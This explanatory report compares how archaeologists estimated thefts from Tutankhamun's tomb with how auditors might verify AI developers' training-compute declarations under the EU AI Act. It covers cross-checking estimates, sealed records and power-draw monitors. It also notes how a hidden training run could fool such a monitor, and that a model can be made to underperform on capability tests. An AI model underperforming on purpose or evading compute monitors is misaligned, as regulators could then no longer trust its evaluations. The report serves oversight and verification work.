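# Tomb inventories and the audit of AI training logs and compute records

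## What is compared in a tomb and in a data centre

Archaeologists can often tell that thieves entered an ancient tomb, and sometimes what they took, by comparing the objects in it with a reference inventory, which is a list or estimate of what the burial once held. Auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar task. Companies that build AI models (developers) train them on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and some laws give developers duties that depend on how much computation they use. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train must notify the European Commission, test the model for risks and report serious incidents. Someone has to check what developers report, and a developer with something to hide may change its records or leave things out. The question is whether comparing records with a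 reference inventory can reveal such changes and omissions when the developer itself writes the inventory.

### Three steps in Tutankhamun's tomb

The comparison has three steps: building a reference inventory, counting what is present, and explaining the difference. The tomb of Tutankhamun, a pharaoh who died around 1323 BC, illustrates each. Howard Carter discovered it in November 1922 and worked on it for about a decade. Thieves had broken in at least twice within a few years of the burial, but officials had tidied up and resealed the doors, so a great deal remained to count.

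Carter's reference inventory was the dockets, short ink labels that the Egyptians wrote on boxes and jars to identify the contents. Carter (1923), in the first volume of *The Tomb of Tut.ankh.Amen*, expected them to be of great value and hoped to use them to return objects to their original boxes and learn "exactly what is missing". But they fall short of a modern inventory. One docket reads "Jewels of gold of the procession made in the bed-chamber" of the king, and another "Gold rings belonging to the funeral procession". Both give a category and an occasion but no number. The edition of the tomb's texts in hieratic, the cursive script of the dockets, in Černý (1965), *Hieratic inscriptions from the tomb of Tut'ankhamun*, takes up only 29 pages and 12 plates. No master list turned up either. Carter (1933), in the third volume of his account, wrote that the whole tomb was void "of any form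 of document".

One docket did give a number, seventeen objects "of lapis lazuli colour", and it was the only docket in the first chamber that bore any relation to what Carter found in the box. The box held sixteen libation vases of dark blue faience, a glazed ceramic, and the seventeenth lay on the floor some distance away. Because the scribe had recorded the number, Carter could tell that thieves had scattered the set but taken none of it. The label for gold rings gives no number, so if three rings remain, the box may have held only those three or many more.

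Modern archaeology is strong at the second step, the count. Carter's team photographed the objects in place beside printed numbers, wrote a card for each one, and gave letters to the separate things inside a box. Murray and Nuttall (1963) turned the cards into a list in *A Handlist to Howard Carter's Catalogue of Objects in Tut'ankhamun's Tomb*. Their entry for a single painted box, number 21, runs from "a" through the alphabet and on to "yy", and includes a child's linen glove, a leopard-skin cloak and ten rolls of bandage. Among all this Carter reported one ancient label, a wooden tag for a pair of the king's sandals. The ancient labelling is far less detailed than the modern list, which limits what anyone can conclude from comparing the two.

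A mismatch between a tomb's records and its contents can have several causes. Carter, who estimated that sixty per cent or more had been lost from one group of treasure boxes, attributed much of the disorder to thieves and to the officials who cleaned up after them. The Met's *Box*, a catalogue entry of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, describes a box labelled for linen that contained headrests. Carter thought priests had put things back in the wrong boxes after a robbery. A more recent interpretation is that the people who prepared the funeral reused and repacked old boxes without relabelling them, in which case thieves did not cause the mismatch. Objects can also go missing long after the burial. *An 18th Dynasty gold necklace for sale* notes that various pieces of jewellery from the tomb never reached the Egyptian Museum in Cairo. Someone who counted the museum's holdings instead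 of using Carter's cards would wrongly attribute this twentieth-century loss to ancient robbers.

### What a training run leaves behind

A training run is one continuous job in which software adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, the software passes a batch of data through the model, computes the loss, a measure of the model's error on that batch, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this for weeks or months. The software records the steps, losses, settings, data and restarts in a training log, and periodically saves a copy of the model so that the job can resume after a fault. The systems that allocate and bill for the chips produce a compute record of which chips ran, for how long and on what job.

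Compute records and declarations use three measures. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a job achieves, and it falls short of 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An invented chip with a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation, performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in one chip-hour. At that rate, the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to roughly 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. If the developer reports its utilisation as 30 per cent, the same chip-hours come to only about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold, so an auditor with an accurate count of chip-hours can still calculate the wrong total.

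Different parties hold different pieces of the evidence.

| Record | Holder | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Training log and saved copies of the model | Developer | How the run went, step by step |
| Compute record | Cloud provider, or the developer if it owns the data centre | Which chips ran, when, and for which customer or job |
| Chip sales | Chip maker or vendor | How many chips a company bought, and so roughly how much it could run |
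| Electricity readings | Power company and data-centre operator | How much power the site drew, and when |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how a regulator might use these records. The AI Act already requires developers to document the compute, time and energy used to train a model. Cloud providers collect data on their customers' jobs for billing and performance monitoring, and a regulator could require chip vendors to disclose large sales. However, the holders in the table are not always separate, since a developer and its cloud provider may belong to the same company, which then holds the records in the first two rows. A developer that rents chips can also split its work among several providers, none of which sees all of it.

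Even when every record is open, people disagree about what belongs in the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory, a common practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving such repeated work out of the count, along with abandoned branches of a project. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call such exclusions loopholes and would count all the compute a developer uses on a model, apart from work that only reduces risks to society. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model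 that served as its teacher. Even when every reported number is true, whether an auditor sees a gap depends on the definition behind the reference inventory, so the parties have to settle that definition before they compare anything.

### Four kinds of gap

A record can go wrong when someone writes it or at any time afterwards. *Alteration* means changing or deleting an entry after it was made, as when an engineer deletes a training log's line about a restart at step 40,000. *Omission* means never entering something that happened, as when the engineer switches logging off before a weekend experiment. An altered record was once correct, so an earlier copy in a backup or in somebody else's hands can expose the change. An omission leaves no earlier copy of the missing entry, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

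The remaining two gaps lie in what the developer tells the auditor, and Erben and colleagues treat them as the two main concerns in enforcing the AI Act's reporting rules. *Under-reporting* means declaring a training run but understating its compute, as when a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.2 × 10^25. An *undeclared run* is one the developer does not report at all, such as a three-week run that trains a second model in another data centre. Both gaps can occur with or without alteration and omission. A developer may under-report by deleting some chip-hours from its compute record, while an undeclared run may have a complete and accurate log that the auditor never sees.

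Omissions and undeclared runs are problems of *completeness*, the property that everything that happened is in the record. Every entry in a log may be true even if the log lacks half of what took place. An auditor can test an entry for truth by looking for supporting evidence, but a missing event leaves no entry to test. Tomb dockets have the same weakness, because a robber who took a whole box, including its lid, would have taken the docket too.

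### The author of the list

The archaeologist can tolerate a good deal of vagueness in the labels on the king's boxes because, as far as anyone can tell, the scribe who wrote them was not the thief. The thieves came later, worked in a hurry and in poor light, and had no reason to correct the labels on the boxes they emptied. The officials who repacked the boxes also ignored the labels. A label may be imprecise or out of date, but nobody wrote it to conceal the robbery.

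An AI developer writes the training log, keeps the saved copies and prepares the declaration. It can therefore remove a run from both the declaration and the log, and an auditor who compares the two will find that they agree. Erben and colleagues concede that their own proposal, which checks a developer's figures against one another, "would not allow for detection of fraudulent reporting".

At Tutankhamun's tomb, the archaeologist looks for objects that are on the list but missing from the room, whereas an undeclared run took place in the data centre but is missing from the list. An auditor can still work as the archaeologist does by using the chips' total capacity as the inventory and counting jobs against it. This method, called compute accounting, involves showing that verified jobs use so much of the known chip time that too little is left for a forbidden one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled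 Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)* presents it as a way for a developer to prove a negative, for instance that it has trained no model above some threshold. The developer provides verification of every job in its data centres, and the total has to match their capacity.

Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the auditor verifies jobs that account for 18 million of them, the remaining 3.6 million are about half of what the invented chip above would need for a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the verified jobs account for only 12 million, the remaining 9.6 million are enough to hide such a run. The auditor relies less on the developer's word here, since a chip maker's sales records can support the count of chips. The developer's word still matters for the jobs, which someone has to verify, and the calculation covers only the chips that the auditor knows about.

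People who work on AI verification have looked for precedents in nuclear arms control, financial accounting and anti-money-laundering rules. This report introduces the comparison with tombs to test their arguments, and the three answers that follow are theirs.

Erben and colleagues argue for cross-checking the developer's own records, because each further estimate of the same run makes under-reporting harder. A second group would seal the records as they are made. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development (2025)* describes chips that would issue signed certificates recording the size of a job or the hours a chip was active. A simpler seal is the commitment, a short code that the developer computes from a record and gives to someone else, so that any later change to the record can be detected.

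The third answer is to measure from outside. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method, tested on simulated data, that looks for the regular rhythm of training steps in a site's power draw and does not require trusting the operator. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports measuring the current drawn by a real chip and flagging activity that did not resemble the operator's permitted, declared work. This second method needs a recording of the permitted work, which serves as its reference inventory. Kimpson warns that if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training later and give no sign that anything is wrong.

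## How Carter estimated what was stolen from Tutankhamun

Carter estimated that at least sixty per cent of the objects in six boxes in the Treasury, a storeroom beyond the king's burial chamber, had been stolen. The boxes had held jewellery, vessels, robes and some of the king's belongings. No list of their contents survived, so Carter worked from four kinds of evidence: the dockets on some of the boxes, the compartments inside them, objects with missing parts, and traces that the thieves left on their way out. The dockets helped less than one might expect. His firmest numbers came from the compartments and the objects with missing parts, but they are not enough to support his percentage.

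### Two break-ins

A flight of steps and a passage lead down to the Antechamber, the first of the tomb's four rooms. A storeroom called the Annexe and the burial chamber both open off the Antechamber, and the Treasury lies beyond the burial chamber. Carter could see that the outermost door had been opened and re-closed twice. The untouched plaster bore Tutankhamun's seals, while the repaired patches bore the seal of the royal cemetery, a jackal with nine captives. Clean white stone chippings filled most of the passage behind the door, but a strip of darker flint ran along the upper left side, where someone had dug a tunnel and someone else had refilled it.

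Broken objects lay on the passage floor, under the filling, so the passage must have been empty when the first thieves came through. Officials then packed it with rubble, so later thieves had to tunnel through it. Carter reckoned that a gang passing baskets of stone back along a chain could have dug the tunnel in seven or eight hours. The tunnel was so narrow that the thieves could have carried only small objects out through it.

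Carter's view of what the thieves wanted changed as he cleared more of the tomb. In 1923 he thought that some water skins in the passage had "obviously" carried water for the plasterers who resealed the doors. By 1933 he had emptied the Annexe, where he found every oil jar unstoppered and empty, some with finger-marks still inside. The jars provided a better explanation for the skins. Carter now believed that one gang had come for metal and another for the costly oils, and that the oil thieves had brought the skins to carry their haul.

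Reeves (1984), in *Studies in the archaeology of the Valley of the Kings*, also finds two periods of theft but divides them differently. In Carter's later account, the metal thieves ransacked all four rooms on the first visit. Reeves thinks the first gang reached only the Antechamber, and the second broke into the Annexe and the burial chamber. He also points to broken lids from Antechamber vessels in the passage, which suggest that the first gang took oils as well. He finds it hard to assign a particular loss to one robbery or the other. The disagreement doesn't affect Carter's estimate of the loss from the Treasury, which covers everything missing, whoever took it. If Reeves is right, everything stolen from the Treasury had to fit through the tunnel.

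### Six boxes in the Treasury

The Egyptians had no locks. They fastened a box by tying cord around a knob on the lid and another on the front, then sealing the cord. Nobody could lift the lid without breaking the seal, so Carter knew from the broken seals that someone had opened these boxes. The seals did not show what was missing, so he had to compare the contents of each box with what he could learn from the box itself about its purpose.

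| Box | Docket or fittings | What Carter found inside |
|---|---|---|
| Casket nearest the door, inlaid with ivory and ebony | Docket for "jewels of gold" | Mixed jewellery, some of it perhaps from other caskets |
| Oval casket in the shape of a cartouche, the ring that encloses a king's name | None reported | Leftover jewellery, a mirror case and some sceptres |
| Plain white box | None reported | A pair of leather sandals and a stone anklet |
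| Large casket with silver-capped feet | Sixteen compartments | A basket, an ivory bowl, writing equipment and an empty mirror case |
| Second plain white box | Damaged docket mentioning a procession | Dried fruit and an ostrich-feather fan |
| Smallest casket | Four compartments; damaged docket ending "of gold" and a reference to the funeral procession | Nothing; its lid lay on top of the oval casket |

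The docket on the first casket lists jewellery but gives no number, so Carter could not compare it with the jewellery he found there to work out how much the thieves had taken. The word for the contents is missing from the docket on the second white box, and neither the fruit nor the fan was an obvious candidate for it.

An ivory box from the Antechamber fared worse. Its docket lists gold rings, but Murray and Nuttall list no rings under the box's number. They list seven shells from a necklace, some bead-work from another object, an ivory handle that may have come from a mirror, a bronze scarab and a fragment of jewelled ornament.

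Reeves trusts dockets more than these cases would suggest. He argues that anyone can usually name a particular missing piece only with something like a docket. For example, Carter found a broken box on the steps outside the first doorway, and its docket recorded "1 silver chain with seal and 3 silver jugs for milk". None of the four turned up. Another docket, on a box from the Annexe, mentions gold vessels and "grasshoppers", which nobody could have identified from an empty space. So a docket could be exact when the scribe took the trouble. In the Treasury, however, the numbers came from the carpenter's work rather than from dockets.

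### Compartments and broken sets

The large casket had sixteen rectangular compartments, which Carter thought were made for gold or silver cosmetic vessels. All sixteen vessels were missing, and somebody had thrown the writing equipment and other odds and ends into the spaces. The smallest casket had four compartments and was empty. The noun on its docket is lost, but the words "of gold" survive, and the compartments suggest that the noun was "vessels" and that there were four of them. Carter therefore reported the theft of "at least twenty vessels", four of them gold.

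The caskets' twenty compartments held twenty vessels only if the people who prepared the burial filled every one, so "at least" is too strong. That they filled them all is a reasonable guess for caskets of this quality in a king's tomb. The evidence for the oil jars in the Annexe is stronger, because finger-marks in the ointment show that those jars had something in them when the thieves arrived.

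A plain box elsewhere in the Treasury had eight compartments lined with linen and shredded papyrus, and someone had put its lid back the wrong way round. Carter had no docket or leftover piece to help him identify the contents, so he could infer that eight objects were missing but not what they were. He suggested from the careful packing that they were fragile, "possibly glass".

The two mirror cases are stronger evidence. Each was made to hold a mirror, and both mirrors were missing. One case, shaped like the Egyptian sign for life, was lined with silver foil, and the other, in a shape symbolising eternity, was lined with gold foil. Carter inferred that the mirrors were silver and gold. He also found pieces of an ivory handle in the Antechamber, where he thought the thieves had snapped it off one of the mirrors and thrown it away. If he matched the handle correctly, at least one case still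 held its mirror when the thieves opened it. There is no similar evidence that any compartment in the caskets still held its contents when the thieves reached it.

The small golden shrine in the Antechamber is a similar case. It held a gilded wooden pedestal with the imprint of a statuette's feet. Carter had very little doubt that the missing figure was solid gold, and compared it with a gold statuette in Lord Carnarvon's collection. Reeves puts a question mark after the word "gold". The footprints show that a figure once stood there and roughly how big it was, but Carter inferred the metal from what thieves like to steal.

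The compartments and mirror cases are the most interesting part of Carter's method for an auditor who is checking a party that writes its own records. This evidence did not depend on a scribe's report, and a thief who wanted to hide the loss of sixteen vessels would have had to remove or rebuild the casket. An auditor can use the total capacity of a developer's chips in a similar way to estimate compute, but either estimate may be too high, because a chip may have stood idle and a compartment may never have held a vessel.

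### Beads in the doorway

Carter also found a trail of beads that the thieves had left on the ground from the Treasury to the entrance passage. The beads were densest at the doorway of the burial chamber, where the thieves had squeezed through a small hole in the masonry. Broken lengths of necklace still hung from the jagged stones, and more beads had fallen into the cracks. He identified parts of at least two necklaces and falcon-headed pieces from the shoulders of broad bead collars.

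From this he could establish the route, the type of object and a minimum of two. He went further and concluded that the thieves had taken every necklace and collar from the caskets except one crude string of resin and lapis lazuli beads. He reasoned partly from custom, since Egyptian funerary practice prescribed many forms of collar and necklace and a royal burial ought to have had them. Custom is a weak basis for a count, because Carter himself remarks later in the same volume that the rules about where each object belonged in a tomb were seldom strictly followed, and there is no obvious reason to think rules about the number of collars in a casket were followed more closely.

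### Testing the sixty per cent

Carter found 43 pieces in the boxes. His list includes ear-rings, pectorals (ornaments worn on the chest), bracelets, sceptres, the mirror cases, the remains of some robes and the writing equipment. He first writes that "our investigations establish" a loss of at least sixty per cent, but two pages later he calls that loss only probable. He does not show his working or say whether he was counting objects or judging by bulk or value.

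If Carter was counting objects, his numbers give a minimum for how many are missing, though he did not do this calculation himself. The 43 pieces were at most 40 per cent of the original contents, so the boxes once held at least 108 pieces (43 ÷ 0.4 = 107.5), and at least 65 are gone. Carter could count 22 losses (twenty vessels and two mirrors), about a third of the 65.

The other 43 missing pieces must have been mostly jewellery, along with whatever the thieves stripped from the robes. Carter says the exact amount of jewellery taken is "impossible to tell". If *J* is the number of these uncounted pieces, the missing share is (22 + *J*) ÷ (65 + *J*), because the 43 surviving pieces and the 22 counted losses add up to 65.

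| Uncounted pieces taken (*J*) | Pieces originally in the boxes | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 34% |
| 20 | 85 | 49% |
| 43 | 108 | 60% |
| 100 | 165 | 74% |

The losses Carter could count suggest that about a third was stolen, provided that all the compartments were full. To reach sixty per cent, he had to assume that the uncounted losses equalled the number of pieces left in the boxes. He had reason to think there were many such losses, because only three bracelets and one finger-ring remained, and some of the surviving ornaments were plainly parts of bigger ones. This makes a heavy loss likely, but it doesn't show whether the loss was closer to fifty per cent or seventy.

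The estimate also depends on what counts as one piece. A necklace can be counted as one piece or as several hundred beads. The writing equipment consists of two palettes, a reed-holder, a burnisher, a bowl and a basket, which Carter may have entered as six pieces or as one set. If he entered six, counting them as one set would reduce the survivors from 43 to 38, and the same sixty per cent loss rate would imply 57 losses instead of 65.

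The percentage also depends on which objects are counted. The thieves never reached the king's mummy, which carried 143 pieces of jewellery and amulets. Adding those to the total of 108 would lower the missing share to about a quarter. Carter's figure therefore applies only to the boxes the thieves had searched, not to the whole tomb.

### Missing from the box, still in the tomb

In a casket in the Antechamber, Carter found some of what had been taken from the boxes, a handful of heavy gold rings tied up in one of the king's scarves. Someone had put them in a fold of the cloth, then twisted and knotted it, as Carter had seen Egyptian villagers do with their coins. He took this for a thief's work. The bundle was valuable, easy to hide and too light to slow anyone down, so he thought no thief would have forgotten it and concluded that the officials had caught the gang in the tomb or soon afterwards,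 with loot still on them. Reeves considers this possible.

Carter later decided that the rings had very probably come from the Treasury caskets. Murray and Nuttall list seven rings and a loose bezel (the ornamental face of a ring) after the scarf. If Carter's sixty per cent counts these eight among the 65 pieces missing from the boxes, the thieves escaped with 57. The eight recovered pieces are the clearest sign of what the thieves selected, though Carter has them only because the thieves failed to get away with them.

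Carter suggested that thieves had moved objects out of another chest in the Treasury but had not stolen them. The chest had a broken seal and a half-open lid, and held only sixteen tiny iron tools, far too few for its size. Black blotches on its floor resembled the black resin on the wooden pedestals of four torch-holders and lamps that he had found on a couch in the Antechamber. The torch-holders would also have fitted inside. He proposed that the thieves had mistaken the gilding for solid gold in poor light, carried the torch-holders next door for a closer look and left them there. He called this a conjecture "in the absence of any other explanation", but the stains and measurements are better evidence than he had for most of the missing jewellery.

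### The officials who tidied up

Carter could seldom make such matches, and he blamed the officials who reclosed the tomb. He wrote that they had worked in a "careless and perfunctory manner", gathering up whatever the thieves had dropped and putting it into the nearest casket. He found parts of one ornament in different boxes. The writing equipment lay in the casket made for vessels, and he could not tell which box it had come from. Because the contents were mixed, he could not compare each box with its own docket, and an estimate made sense only for the six boxes together.

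The same had happened in the Antechamber. The largest part of a jewelled corslet, a garment of gold, glass and faience worn round the body, was in a box of blue vases. Most of its collar was in the golden shrine, and other pieces were in two more boxes, on the floor, in the passage and on the staircase. Until Carter and his colleagues fitted them together, a cataloguer could have recorded several damaged objects where there had been one. Some pieces were still missing when Carter published his first volume, and he hoped to find them in the rooms he had yet to clear. A list of losses made then would have included pieces that were still in the tomb.

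The repacking also ruined things that the thieves had only thrown about. The officials had crammed sandals into one box so tightly that the metal toe-piece of one went through its own sole and into the next sandal. Robes sewn with beads and gold had rotted where they lay crushed against other objects. Carter often had to sacrifice the cloth to recover its decorative pattern, and he wrote that his work would have been easier if the officials had left the garments strewn on the floor.

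The evidence from the Annexe supports him, because the officials never touched that room or even filled the hole in its doorway. When Carter first saw the three hundred or so objects heaped up inside, he thought he could learn little or nothing from such disorder. But his team photographed and numbered each object before moving it. From those records he deduced that the burial party had put in nearly forty wine jars first, then at least thirty-five vessels of oil, then 116 baskets of fruit, and had piled furniture on top. He also deduced that the oil thieves had thrown the furniture from side to side to reach the oil. One thief's footprints were still on a box. Carter admitted that he could seldom prove such deductions, but he learned more about the robberies from the Annexe than from the rooms that the officials had tidied.

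Carter did think the officials had stolen nothing, because they had put back small valuables that they could easily have hidden. The argument is weak, since the thieves also left solid gold behind. (Carter himself was later suspected of taking objects from the tomb.) If an official took a ring while tidying, Carter's estimate includes it in the sixty per cent he attributed to the robbers.

A new list would have settled what was stolen, and the officials may have had someone able to write one. Carter thought the man in charge was possibly Maya, the overseer of the royal treasury, who had probably supervised the digging of the tomb and had given two of the funerary figures in its Treasury. But Carter found no such list. The officials put their seals only on the doors and, as Reeves notes, resealed none of the boxes. Checking those seals can show that nobody came in afterwards, but not what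 was in the boxes when the officials left.

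## The case for cross-checking the developer's own records

The officials who tidied Tutankhamun's tomb left no list of what they put back. An AI developer leaves an auditor far more to work with. By the end of a large training run, it has a plan for the run, a training log, a compute record, bills for chips and electricity, and a finished model that other people can test. Because these all relate to the same events, a developer that falsifies one has to change the others to match, and keeping them all consistent is much harder than inventing one false number.

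Erben and colleagues build their proposal on this idea. They would have a developer estimate its training compute twice, once from the model and once from the chips, and treat a very large gap between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. They wrote as outside experts and do not speak for the European Commission, but the Commission's science service, the JRC (2025), ran the project in close collaboration with the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

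### Counting from the model and from the chips

The first estimate starts from the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the software runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to see how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

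training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because some models use only some of their parameters to process each token. A hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters might use 40 billion for each token, and only those 40 billion belong in the formula.

The second estimate starts from the chips:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

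The chip maker's data sheet lists peak speed, which depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform close to 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Utilisation in language-model training usually falls between 20 and 60 per cent.

A developer can calculate the model-based estimate before training begins, but justifying it requires revealing the model's size and the amount of training data, which the developer may regard as trade secrets. The chip-based estimate reveals less, and it works for any training method because it counts whatever the chips did. Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation, though they want developers to supply both.

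### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, shows how the two estimates work in practice. Erben and colleagues put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the first formula, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra work of processing long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25. The difference is about 6 per cent, so the simple formula is good enough for most purposes.

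The second formula's inputs include Meta's 16,384 H100 chips, which have a combined peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Erben and colleagues present Meta's technical report as an example of the documentation a regulator needs, but they note that it omits specific training timelines. An auditor with only that report would have to assume a duration. Runs of this kind usually last two to four months, and the table gives the resulting compute at low, medium and high utilisation.

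| Length of run | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| 120 days | 3.4 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

The highest figure in the table is six times the lowest, so an auditor can't confirm an exact declaration from the number of chips. But the auditor can still tell that the run crossed the AI Act's threshold, because every figure is above 10^25. If Meta had declared less than that, an auditor who knew only the chip count and the usual ranges would have had good reason to question the declaration.

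The auditor can also combine the formulas to predict how long the run should have lasted. At 40 per cent utilisation, the two estimates match if the run lasted about 67 days. If the compute record shows a much shorter or longer run, at least one of the inputs is wrong.

### When the two estimates are really one

Utilisation can ruin this check. Developers often report it as model FLOP utilisation, which compares the number of tokens the system processed per second with the most it could have processed at peak speed. With the simple formula for the work per token, that is:

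utilisation = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (chips × peak speed)

If an auditor puts this figure into the chip-based formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × active parameters × tokens per second × time. Tokens per second multiplied by time is the number of training tokens, so the result is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, which is the first formula. The two estimates will therefore agree no matter how badly the developer has misstated its tokens.

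For an independent check, the auditor needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' activity logs. Erben and colleagues say that a chip-based check requires utilisation logs for the whole run, among other records. Without these logs, the auditor can still calculate the utilisation that the declaration implies. If Meta had truthfully reported 16,384 chips and 67 days but claimed less than 10^25 FLOP, the implied utilisation would have been below 11 per cent, about half the low end of the usual range.

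### How far honest estimates can differ

Even an honest developer who estimates training compute by two methods will rarely get the same answer from both. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two. Across 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, the typical difference was a factor of 1.4.

The two compute estimates can differ for several reasons. Calculations that chips repeat to save memory raise the chip-based estimate but not the other. An auditor who uses the peak speed for 8-bit numbers when the developer trained with 16-bit ones will double the estimate. If two jobs share a chip, the standard utilisation measure cannot separate them. For that case, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed for the smallest number format, accepting that the result may be too high. They also recommend that regulators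 allow a margin of error, because both formulas are approximate.

A dishonest developer could exploit a factor-of-two margin. If its true figure is 1.8 × 10^25 and it falsely reports half that as its chip-based estimate, the gap looks no larger than an honest discrepancy.

Erben and colleagues set a much higher threshold for suspicion, treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Even a gap that large may be a mistake. Someone who entered all 600 billion parameters of the invented model above, instead of the 40 billion active ones, would overestimate its compute fifteenfold. For smaller gaps, the regulator can ask the developer to justify each estimate and disclose the numbers behind it.

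The tenfold rule looks too lenient beside another of their recommendations, to use the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure. For estimates *a* and *b*, that is 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*), which stays close to the smaller estimate. Suppose the developer of a run the size of Llama's honestly reports 3.8 × 10^25 from the model but falsely reports 5.7 × 10^24 from the chips. The harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the AI Act's threshold, although the gap is less than sevenfold. An ordinary average would give 2.2 × 10^25. A regulator that used the harmonic mean would therefore have to investigate any gap well above twofold, or a developer could escape its duties by falsifying only one estimate.

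### Energy and test scores

Electricity use gives a third estimate. The auditor divides the energy used in training by the power each chip draws, including its share of cooling and networking, to get chip-hours for the chip-based formula. At a round one kilowatt per chip, 16,384 chips would use about 26 million kilowatt-hours in 67 days. A developer that reported only a quarter of the compute would have to explain what used the other 20 million or so.

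This check works only if somebody measured the energy. The AI Act asks for a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a developer that does not know the figure can base it on the computational resources it used. An energy figure estimated this way is the compute declaration in different units, so it will match the declaration even if the declaration is false. The auditor should therefore ask how the developer got its energy figure before using it as a check.

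A fourth estimate needs none of the developer's records. Researchers have found that a language model's error falls smoothly as its size, training data and compute increase. Erben and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use this relationship to infer, from tests of a finished model, roughly how much compute went into it. They propose this for spot checks, for instance on models whose developers declare compute well below the threshold. The inference is imprecise because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. A developer can also deliberately make a model underperform on tests. Still, an auditor has reason to look more closely at a model that performs far better than its declared compute would suggest.

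### What EU law lets an auditor demand

These checks are practical in the European Union because the AI Act already obliges developers to supply most of the numbers.

| Provision | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Article 52 | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the 10^25 threshold, with the information needed to demonstrate it |
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Technical documentation of the model, which the AI Office can request |
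| Article 91 | Further documents and information that the Commission requests |

The compute entry in Annex XI, as published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, covers "the computational resources used to train the model", the training time and other relevant details of the training. Companies that sign the European Commission's (2025) Code of Practice also commit to keeping their documentation up to date. Separate guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include an annex on training compute.

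These duties cover compute totals, but Annex XI does not name training logs or compute records. A developer could satisfy the wording on compute with a single number. The Commission would then have to use Article 91 to ask for the records behind that number, which Erben and colleagues believe it has the power to do.

The notice under Article 52 could help an auditor check a developer's final declaration if it arrives before training starts. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give notice when they commit resources to a run, between a few days and two weeks before training. By then a developer has decided how many chips and how much data it will use, and it can predict utilisation and the shortest and longest likely duration. An auditor can compare those predictions with the final declaration, so a developer that wanted to understate the run would have to plan its lie before training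 began. This check would not catch a developer that intended to hide a run from the start, because that developer would send no notice.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that the Commission can now request documents, obtain access to models and require corrective action. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's turnover. The Commission has also proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

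The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Training compute was not among the reported topics, so there is no public sign yet that the Commission has cross-checked any developer's figures.

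It may also lack the people to do so. In a report cited by Lawfare, the organisation Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. Nobody knows how many models they would have to check. Erben and colleagues' projections for the number of models above the threshold between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

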